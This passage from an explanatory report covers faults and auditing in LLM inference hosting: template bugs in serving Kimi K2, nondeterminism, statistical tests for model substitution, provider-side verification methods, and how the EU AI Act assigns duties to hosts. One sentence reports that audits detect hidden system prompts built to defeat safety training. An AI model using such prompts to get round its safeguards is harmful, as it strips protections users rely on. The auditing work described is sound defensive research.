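A correct prompt ends with markers that open the assistant's turn. The template adds them when it receives an argument called add_generation_prompt. Kimi's template function accepted this argument only through a catch-all for extra options. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the arguments that a function names explicitly, so it silently dropped this one. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text.

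Fixing that revealed another fault, which occurred when an earlier assistant message had called a tool and contained no text. vLLM converts such a message into a list holding one empty piece of text. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including its brackets.

The remaining fault came after generation. Moonshot's format for identifying a search call is "functions.search:2", but when the conversation contained identifiers in another format, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser could not find the dot, so it discarded the entire call, which was otherwise valid. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the model reads them. Correcting the two prompt faults also made the bad identifiers rarer, so the three faults were not independent.

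After the fixes, vLLM's post reports 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts in its results table but 971 in its text, without explaining the difference. Either figure is more than four times the original 218, but roughly a quarter of the calls were still invalid. Some used tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that appeared only earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of any tool not on the current list. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, so an error that the model itself was prone to appeared there but not on Moonshot's service.

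Finding the faulty layer doesn't always identify the responsible company, and in this case it is hard to say which company was to blame. Moonshot wrote the template and shipped it with the weights. vLLM's developers wrote the security rule that dropped the argument, and the engineer defends the rule as a deliberate choice. A company that hosted the model on vLLM would have written neither, but its customers would have got the broken service. The two formatting problems were serving faults, since a correct serving stack removes them, yet Moonshot fixed both by editing files that it distributes with the model.

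The calls to unavailable tools are even harder to classify. As with an omitted safety filter, the answer depends on whether Moonshot's specification requires the Enforcer. An investigator who used the official service as the only reference would have blamed the host either way. Using two references, the developer's service and a plain installation of the published files, is safer. If the two behave differently, the developer may be relying on a safeguard that other hosts don't have.

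Whether a host passes also depends on which score is used. The final vLLM run scored 84% on a measure of whether the model called a tool when the official service did. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* gives 73% as a rough pass mark on that measure, for a version of the test based on a later model, K2 Thinking. A host judged only on that measure could pass while a quarter of its tool calls were invalid.

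### Why the same request gets different answers

Part of the variation between runs comes from sampling. The investigator can remove it by fixing the random seed or by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the server always pick the most probable token. Even then, replies can differ. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large Qwen model was asked about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

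The results varied because batch size affects rounding. Many engineers blame processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because the same batch gives the same result every time. The results still look random to a single user, because batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control.

Batch-invariant inference removes this source of variation by adding the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies were identical with it. It also slows inference. In another test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which a single request that needed repeatable output cut a server's throughput by 56%. An investigator replaying a few hundred requests can usually accept the slowdown. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the engine offers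 the feature in beta on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips.

In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,380 test questions under various settings and counted how many answers flipped between right and wrong. Sending the same questions in a different order flipped 1.72% of them. Seven features that speed up inference and should not affect the output, including cache reuse, flipped 1.47% to 1.78%, about as many as reordering did. Storing the cache in 8 bits flipped 3.36%. With batch-invariant inference, the seven features left every answer the same word for word, but the 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91%, all of which could then be attributed to the cache format.

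Without batch-invariant inference, the investigator has to measure the background variation first. Rane restarted an unchanged system three times, and pairs of runs differed on 25 to 62 questions. When the pair with the fewest differences served as the baseline, the test wrongly failed the remaining run, so Rane recommends at least three runs of the reference. It also helps to compare outcomes and ignore wording, because a restart changed the text of about a quarter of the replies but the correctness of only 1.38%.

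*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that results from Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant method still depend on the type of chip. They can also change with the number of chips that share the model, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses. vLLM's batch-invariant mode also replaces some of the engine's ordinary code, so it may remove the bug the investigator is looking for. If a failure disappears when the mode is on, the investigator has reason to examine the ordinary code more closely.

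### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a harmful reply occurs in 1% of runs on the reference and 4% on the host. Ten runs on each would probably show no failures on either. The usual approach is to choose a number of runs that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If *p*₀ is the reference's failure rate and *p*₁ the host's, the number of runs needed on each system is approximately

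*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With the rates above, *n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0384) / 0.0009, or about 420 runs on each system. The formula slightly underestimates *n* when failures are this rare, and an exact test would need nearer 490. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 on each system.

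The runs must be independent. On a perfectly repeatable system, 420 runs with the same seed amount to one run, so the investigator should vary the seed and keep the rest of the setup fixed. Testing several layers also raises the risk of a false alarm. With five separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly implicating at least one harmless layer is about 23%. Repeating any positive test with fresh seeds is a simple way to reduce this risk.

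If the reference produces no failures in 420 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, based on the usual 95% upper limit of 3/*n* for *n* runs.

### What the rates say about one incident

If the host fails 4% of the time and the reference 1%, the excess fraction is (4 − 1)/4 = 75%. Over many runs, the host produces four failures for every one on the reference, so three of those four are extra. It is tempting to conclude that there is a 75% probability that the host's serving stack caused a particular injury. That follows only under some fairly strong assumptions:

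- The test repeats the conditions of the incident, including the software version, the route and, where it matters, the load on the server.
- The serving stack is the only difference between the two systems.
- The rates are for the input that led to the injury. An average over many prompts won't do, because one prompt may fail everywhere and another only on the host.
- The host's settings never prevent a failure that the reference would have produced.

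The last assumption is often false. If only that one fails, 75% is a minimum, and the true probability could be as high as 100%. Rane's 8-bit cache shows how far such a minimum can be below the true value. In the batch-invariant test, the cache changed the result on 132 questions, but accuracy fell by only 0.47 points, or about 16 questions. So it must have turned roughly 74 answers from right to wrong and 58 from wrong to right. The net loss accounts for only 16 of the 74 errors the cache caused.

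The 75% estimate is also imprecise. With 420 runs on each system, the investigator would expect about 17 failures on the host and four on the reference, which gives a 95% interval for the excess fraction of about 30% to 92%. A test of this size can show that the host is worse, but it can't measure precisely how much worse, and a claim about a single injury may need several times as many runs.

If the host saved the random seed, the investigator can examine the harmful reply itself. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed a provider's reply into a trusted installation and check, token by token, whether the same seed would have produced the same token. On correctly run systems, over 98% of tokens matched. If the peanut recipe differs from the reference exactly where it adds the peanuts, that mismatch is more direct evidence about the incident than any failure rate. It is not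 conclusive, because harmless rounding differences also cause occasional mismatches, and Karvonen and colleagues base their verdicts on many tokens together.

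## Checking an inference provider from outside

A deployer or outside auditor who sees only a host's replies can test whether they follow the same pattern as replies from a trusted reference running the same model. If the host cooperates, it can also supply evidence about its calculations.

### Model equality testing

A host's replies vary even when it runs the model faithfully, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares distributions of replies instead of single replies. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the host and the reference model, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

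Their test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (or the same character, if the host returns only text). If *A* is the average count for a pair of replies, the test calculates

*D* = *A*(reference, reference) + *A*(host, host) − 2*A*(reference, host)

If the host runs the same model as the reference, its replies are about as similar to the reference replies as those are to each other, and *D* is close to zero. To check whether *D* is larger than chance would explain, the auditor can shuffle the "host" and "reference" labels many times and recalculate *D* each time. An original value above nearly all the shuffled ones indicates that the distributions differ.

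With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical signature in the text). In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

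A large *D* doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the gap in their accuracy (*R*² = 0.39).

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply per prompt from the host but many from the reference, so the auditor must be able to run the weights. The test works as follows:

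1. The auditor sends the host 100 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. The reference writes 100 replies to each prompt at the same settings.
3. The auditor scores every reply using the reference's probabilities. Each token gets a rank, with 1 for the token the reference thought most likely, 2 for the next and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a predictable reply scores low.
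4. For each prompt, the auditor finds *r*, the share of the reference's replies that score lower than the host's, breaking ties at random.
5. The auditor tests whether the 100 values of *r* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the host runs the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The values of *r* should then be uniform. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

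*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest value. The auditor concludes that the host differs if identical models would produce an *ω*² this large less than 5% of the time.

The way the values depart from uniform suggests the cause. Values bunched near 1 mean that the host keeps producing tokens that are unlikely under the reference, as a different or damaged model might. Values bunched near 0 mean that its replies are too predictable, which a lower temperature could explain. A uniform result is weaker evidence than a departure, since two models can produce different replies with similar scores.

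Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the average was 39% to 64%. For 8-bit copies, it was 5% to 13%, not much higher than the false alarm rate. Hidden system prompts designed to defeat safety training were much easier to detect, at 86% to 90%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the test on live services. It flagged Llama 3.2 3B on two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in at least 96% of trials. Gao and colleagues' test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time, but the cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

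The same comparison included a harmless change of graphics chip. The rank test flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials and the older test in 8% to 14%, although both should have flagged it in about 5%. An auditor should therefore try the test on a second trusted machine before accusing a provider.

### Cheaper tests from 2026

Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these biases to fingerprint models. Bruckner prompts each model for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100 or a favorite color, and compares how often each answer occurs. He collected about 326,000 replies from 165 models through OpenRouter for under $35.

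The distance between two fingerprints runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.14 for two halves of the same model's answers, 0.23 for the same model on different hosts and 0.46 for different models. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the audit wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. A 240-query version had an error rate of about 9.5%. The method excludes models that always reason before answering, including some of the most important ones.

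Zhang, Zhang and Qin (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026) also ask for random numbers and strings, but their audit, IRIS, is built for gateways that may send only some requests to another model. If *P* is the advertised model's output distribution, *R* the substitute's and *ε* the share of requests affected, the customer's responses follow the distribution (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εR*. IRIS estimates *ε*, tries to identify the substitute and calculates beforehand how many queries it will need. Among pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough, IRIS detected substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of requests went to the substitute, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

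Both studies compared hosts that claimed to serve the same model. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs, while Bruckner flagged 10 of 34. The studies covered different hosts and models, and they also used different criteria. IRIS tests for any deviation from the reference, including small effects of quantization and chip-level code. Nearly every host will deviate somewhat, and I expect most of those differences to be harmless. Bruckner flagged a pair only if its distance exceeded that of the closest 5% of pairs of *different* models. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) similarly found that two measures of deviation could rank the same routes in different orders.

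Identity tests can also miss the faults that matter most here, in which the host runs the right model badly. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that a method built to tell one model from another typically won't detect a new serving configuration under the same name. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) explains that IRIS is designed to ignore changes in reasoning effort because they don't earn a gateway anything when customers pay by the token. Those changes can still spoil the answer. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), passing an equality test doesn't certify faithful serving, since the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

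### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

A deployer may care more about whether a host gives worse answers than whether it differs. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on August 4, 2026 to measure this for open-weight models. The company runs three tests on each host: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard reasoning questions, and 25 questions about sets of documents totaling around 100,000 tokens. It divides each score by the score of a reference deployment and averages the three ratios, so 100% means the host matches the reference.

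Artificial Analysis hosts the reference itself, using the official weights and the settings that the model's developer and the serving software recommend. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the chips, software versions and launch settings, so a host that disputes its score can try to reproduce the reference. Each result has a date and a 95% confidence interval that allows for variation in both the host's runs and the reference's. A host counts as matching the reference if its interval includes 100%.

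The largest published gap in tool calling was for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, where some hosts scored 22% and the reference scored 37%. Artificial Analysis attributes such gaps to differences in how hosts parse and format tool calls. For GLM-5.2, hosts with the lowest output limits cut the model off before it finished reasoning and got at most half the reference score on the reasoning test. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

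The overall score can hide a serious fault. A host that scored 22% on tool calling but matched the reference on the other two tests would still get about 86%, so a business that depends on tool calls should check that score separately. The intervals reflect only how much results vary when the same questions are repeated. They don't show how a host would do on other questions, which is a weakness when one test has only 25 questions. None of the three tests measures refusals, which quantization can weaken without reducing ordinary quality.

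Version 1.1, released on November 9, 2026, corrected the answer keys for two of those 25 questions and updated the model that grades the answers. It also raised the number of repeats on that test from 10 to 25, which narrows the interval by about 40% if the variation between runs stays the same. Long-context scores from before and after this update are not strictly comparable.

### Why a difference does not show intent

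A host might serve a cheaper model to save money, but a bug, an approved form of quantization or an update to the weights can produce the same test result. Bruckner therefore presents the anomalies as statistical deviations, not as accusations of fraud. In one case, GPT-4's fingerprints on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service were 0.39 apart. The gap is surprisingly large, but it doesn't show which service changed something, or why.

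Some findings are harder to explain innocently. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of resellers in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. Some replaced the advertised model entirely, and one served the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B instead of GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues still list misconfiguration as a possible cause, alongside cost control and misrepresentation. To show intent, an accuser would need other evidence, such as the host's internal messages or configuration history.

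### Evidence the provider helps to make

A provider that wants to prove it ran the right model can record evidence while it generates each reply. It could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the weights. But one such system takes 986 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 23 days for a 2,000-token reply. Researchers have proposed three methods that need less computation.

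In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing each token. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the last layer in compressed form. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting values with the saved ones. This is much faster than generating the reply, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. Small rounding differences don't matter much, because they affect large values the least.

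In tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision that Ong and colleagues tried, with no false alarms. It might well have caught the host in the hypothetical cooking case, because a checker using the full conversation would get different activations from those of a host that had dropped the allergy message. But the prompt tests only added instructions, and Ong and colleagues say that subtle changes are harder to detect. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations and did not test cache compression. TOPLOC doesn't check how the server picks a token from the probabilities, so it would probably have missed Anthropic's sampling bug. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real training project that used TOPLOC to check work done on strangers' computers.

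Auditors usually can't get the weights of a closed model. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead have the provider publish a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model, which binds the provider to that model without revealing it. The provider also commits to the scores behind each token it serves. An auditor sends ordinary requests, then asks for proof of how far those scores were from the full-precision model's. The prototype produces the proofs inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that its owner can't tamper with, so the auditor has to trust the chip maker.

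*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces AFTUNE, which also relies on an enclave but can check work long after it happened. The provider divides the model into blocks of layers, saves the numbers that pass between them and sends the client hashes (short codes that would expose any later alteration). The client can later pick a block for the enclave to recompute. Only one block has to fit in the enclave at a time, so the method can handle models too large to run there whole.

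| Method | What a passed check supports | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The reply's activations fit the claimed model, prompt and precision | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; 0.26 milliseconds per token |
| IMMACULATE | Sampled replies stayed close to the committed model | Up to about 1% of throughput; each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply |
| AFTUNE | The sampled blocks were computed correctly from the recorded inputs | "Modest" overhead, plus storage for the intermediate numbers |

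None of these checks shows that the reply was safe. A harmful reply caused by a fault in the model would pass all three, since the provider would have run the model correctly.

### Intermittent faults and past incidents

An outside audit can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests, the number of random probes needed for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

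Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, a tester would have needed 373 independent probes for a 95% chance that at least one was misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, where the share peaked at 0.18%, the tester would have needed about 1,660. In the worst hour on Anthropic's own service, when the share was 16%, 18 probes would have been enough.

These figures are minimums, because a probe can encounter a fault and still get a normal-looking answer. If only one in ten misrouted requests had produced a visibly bad answer, the first figure would have been about 3,740. The formula also assumes that each probe has an independent chance of encountering the fault. Anthropic's routing was sticky, meaning it tended to send follow-up requests to the same servers, so hundreds of probes from one account could all have gone to healthy servers. An auditor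 would have needed to spread the probes over many accounts and several days.

Sampled proofs have the same difficulty. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider alters at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would barely be profitable. At that rate, if a check catches 1% of altered replies, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of at least one detection. The profit assumption doesn't apply to bugs, which can affect a smaller share of requests. If a bug alters 0.8% of them, the same calculation gives about 37,400 audited requests.

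Even a very large audit today may test a different service from the one running when an injury happened last month. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where it replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. Either kind of drift can make an old audit obsolete or prevent a new one from reproducing an old failure. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the version in compliance documents may not be the one customers were getting, so the provider's documentation may not settle what was running.

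The best substitute is a dated series of earlier tests. A deployer can save replies to a fixed set of prompts and later use model equality testing to compare them with the service's current replies. This works for closed models because it doesn't require the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) makes frequent checks more affordable by using prompts on which even a tiny change to the model can alter the answer. It reports that its method costs one-thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only outputs. A difference between two dates shows that something changed in that period, but not that the change caused the injury.

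Only a record of the request can tie the evidence to a particular reply. TOPLOC and AFTUNE can produce such a record if the provider was already using them at the time and kept the data. IMMACULATE allows the provider to delete its records after a set period if nobody has asked for an audit, so a deployer that first hears of an injury months later may have nothing left to check.

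## Who owes which duties under the EU AI Act

Even if tests show that a host's serving stack caused a failure, the host may not have broken any rule. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, assigns duties by legal role. These roles don't match the technical layers, and none of them is for an inference provider. A company that runs someone else's open weights may have almost no duties under the Act, while the small business that rents its service has several. Compensation for injuries depends mostly on other laws.

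### The roles in the Act

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many applications. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds the components people need to use it, such as an interface. In the hypothetical cooking case, the weights are a model and the assistant is a system.

Most questions about roles turn on a few definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces from the Act:

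- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. Giving it away still counts.
- A downstream provider is the provider of an AI system with a model built into it, whether its own model or another company's.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
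- Making available on the market means supplying a system or a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Placing on the market means doing so for the first time.
- A distributor is a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI *system* available.

The cooking business is the provider of an AI system, and also a downstream provider because the system contains a model. If it runs the assistant for customers on its own website, it is probably an AI Act deployer as well. Its customers are not AI Act deployers, because they use the assistant to cook at home. A business that bought a finished chatbot and used it under the maker's name would only be an AI Act deployer.

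The developer is normally the provider of the model in all four hosting arrangements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025, reproduced in PPC Land, 2025) confirm that this holds even when the developer uploads the model to another company's repository. The legal position of the company that runs the weights varies more across them.

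| Arrangement | Role of the company that runs the weights |
|---|---|
| Developer serves its own model | Provider of the model, and of any chatbot it offers under its own name |
| Cloud company resells the model | No clear role for the model; distributor of any finished AI systems it resells |
| Independent host serves open weights | No clear role |
| Deployer runs the weights | Provider of the system, and often an AI Act deployer too |

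### Companies that only host open weights

A host that sells access to someone else's open weights makes a general-purpose AI model available in the Act's sense, but that alone creates no duty. The host isn't the model's provider, since it neither developed the model nor had it developed, and the developer has usually put the weights on the EU market already. The host isn't a distributor either, because distributors under the Act supply AI systems rather than models. On this reading, the host has no role under the Act. The Commission's repository example gives this reading some support, although a repository only stores the files, while an inference provider runs the model.

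One could also argue that the host supplies an AI system. A server that turns prompts into replies fits the Act's broad definition of an AI system fairly well, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI system includes systems meant to be integrated into others. The host would then probably be a provider, not just a distributor, because it assembled the engine, template and parser and sells the result under its own name.

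The main objection is that the Act's preamble lists programming interfaces (APIs) as a way to supply a *model*. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat first offering a model through an API or a cloud service as placing it on the market. The objection isn't decisive, because the preamble's list also includes chatbots and mobile apps, which certainly are systems. In its briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May complains that there is little guidance on where one AI system ends and another begins.

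For a bare API, it seems more natural to read the Act as giving the host no role. But many hosts also run a web page where visitors can chat with the models. That page has an interface and carries the host's brand, so the host is probably a system provider there, even if the same servers also answer API requests.

According to the guidelines, a developer that has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way" is not the model's provider there. If a business builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the business becomes the model's provider. It would then have to publish a summary of the model's training data, which it has probably never seen. The guidelines don't cover a host that offers EU customers access to such a model without building anything on it. A business choosing a model should therefore check whether the license excludes the EU, even if a European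 host offers the model.

A host has no general duty, under any of these readings of its role, to follow the developer's specification or tell customers that it has quantized the model. This is a bigger gap than the missing label, and it makes the dispute over the host's role less important. The Act's duties for distributors apply only to high-risk systems, and the provider of an ordinary chatbot mostly has to disclose the use of AI.

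### What the model's developer must provide

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to downstream providers, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative within it.

The documentation for downstream providers is the most useful of these to someone investigating a fault. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, this documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it. Providers must offer this information without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. Annex XII of the Act also requires them to include the maximum size of inputs,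 such as the length of the context window. In the cooking case, the business would have needed to compare that figure with the host's shorter limit.

However, Article 53 gives this information to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. A host that only runs the weights has no clear right to it, even though the host has to configure the engine and template correctly. Article 53 also does not require the host to tell the business how its service differs from the developer's specification. Downstream providers can complain to the Commission's AI Office about a model provider that breaks the rules, but they have no matching right to complain about a host.

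Developers of open models can escape the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. To qualify, a developer must meet all of these conditions:

- The license lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The developer doesn't charge for any of this, including indirectly.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.
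- The model doesn't pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Many open-weight models fail the license test. In PPC Land's copy of the guidelines, the Commission rules out licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licenses that require further permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 license requires such permission above 700 million monthly users. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions, and also the sale of a hosted version as long as the weights remain freely available elsewhere.

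The condition on usage information matters for serving faults. According to the guidelines, this information should include the technical means needed to integrate the model and, where appropriate, its configuration. That arguably includes the chat template, since a host can't run a chat model properly without it. A developer that published weights but kept the template private might therefore lose the exemption. It is less clear whether a developer would lose it by publishing a template that breaks on a popular engine, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.

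The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception.

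Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. When a cloud company runs a closed model, some of that infrastructure belongs to the cloud company, so the developer presumably has to require the company by contract to protect it. With open weights, the developer may not know where the copies are running.

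### Quantization and the one-third indicator

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this threshold applies only to changes made by other companies. When developers quantize or fine-tune their own models, the result is legally still the same model.

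Quantization will never come close to the threshold. The Commission treats training compute as roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If the number of parameters stays the same, it cancels out, leaving

modification compute / original compute ≈ tokens used in the modification / tokens used in training

Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a host calibrates its quantized copy with 260,000 tokens of sample text. The ratio is about 0.000000026, roughly 13 million times smaller than the one-third threshold. Quantizing by simple rounding needs no sample text. Changing the chat template involves no training and doesn't change the weights, so it may not count as a modification of the model.

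Yet these changes can greatly affect behavior, as Kadadekar's refusal tests and the Kimi K2 case showed. Whether such a change could make the host a provider depends on how strictly one reads the one-third indicator. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and one third as a rule of thumb, so a destructive quantization could qualify in principle. The European Commission's answers page is stricter, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third.

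The CMS reading fits the wording of the guidelines better, but it probably poses little risk to a host. The Commission justifies the indicator on the grounds that modifications typically involve training on more data, so it does not seem to have had quantization in mind. The guidelines mention quantization only as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

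If a host became a provider in this way, it would only have to document the modification. For an ordinary model, this duty would be fairly light, and useful because customers would learn how the host had compressed the weights. If it modified a model with systemic risk, the host would also take on the much heavier duties in Article 55.

The indicator can be oddly strict for companies that do retrain models. If a modifier can't determine or estimate the original training compute, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. For an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the normal threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the substitute is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 60 times lower. A customer that retrains the model can therefore become a provider because the developer didn't disclose its compute.

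### How another company becomes responsible for a high-risk system

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are mostly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses that Annex III lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 25 determines who has the provider's duties when someone rebrands, changes or repurposes such a system. A distributor, importer, AI Act deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it

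- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider by changing the chatbot's purpose. Slaughter and May ask whether simply using the chatbot for that task would be enough, and the answer is not yet clear. They also see "a degree of legal fiction" in the arrangement, because the new provider takes on duties that assume knowledge or control it may not have.

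Article 25 deals with part of this problem by requiring the original provider, which no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, to cooperate closely with the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified that this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the product's terms might be enough, and many companies will presumably add it.

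A host could become a provider by making a substantial modification to a high-risk system. The Act defines this as a change that was not planned for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that either affects the system's compliance, including its accuracy and robustness, or changes its purpose. If a host quantized a hiring tool's model from 16 bits to 4 after the assessment and the tool became much less accurate, that could well qualify. The amount of compute is irrelevant to this test, so quantization might be a substantial modification of a system even if it is trivial under the rules for models. The host may not know that its customer runs a high-risk system.

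Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement covers paid inference services, whatever other role the host has. It is the Act's best way to get information about a host's context limit, precision and template, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

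Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source license don't need such an agreement. This exception should cover the developers of open-source engines such as vLLM, but it excludes general-purpose AI models. On its face, then, the publisher of an open-weight model needs a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, even though the publisher can't know who those companies are. The publisher might argue that its license is the written agreement, or that it doesn't "supply" a model to someone who merely downloads it. The second argument is rather weak, because the Act wouldn't have needed to exclude models from the exception if publishing them didn't count as supplying them.

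The Omnibus extended the agreement requirement to AI models. It also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching these cooperation and agreement duties.

Guidance on these duties is overdue. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, and Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January that the AI Office was drafting guidance on the Act during the year. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned documents, which includes one on responsibilities along the value chain and another on substantial modification. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

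### What the Digital Omnibus changed and when the rules apply

Companies still have time before they need that guidance. The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before those rules would have started to apply.

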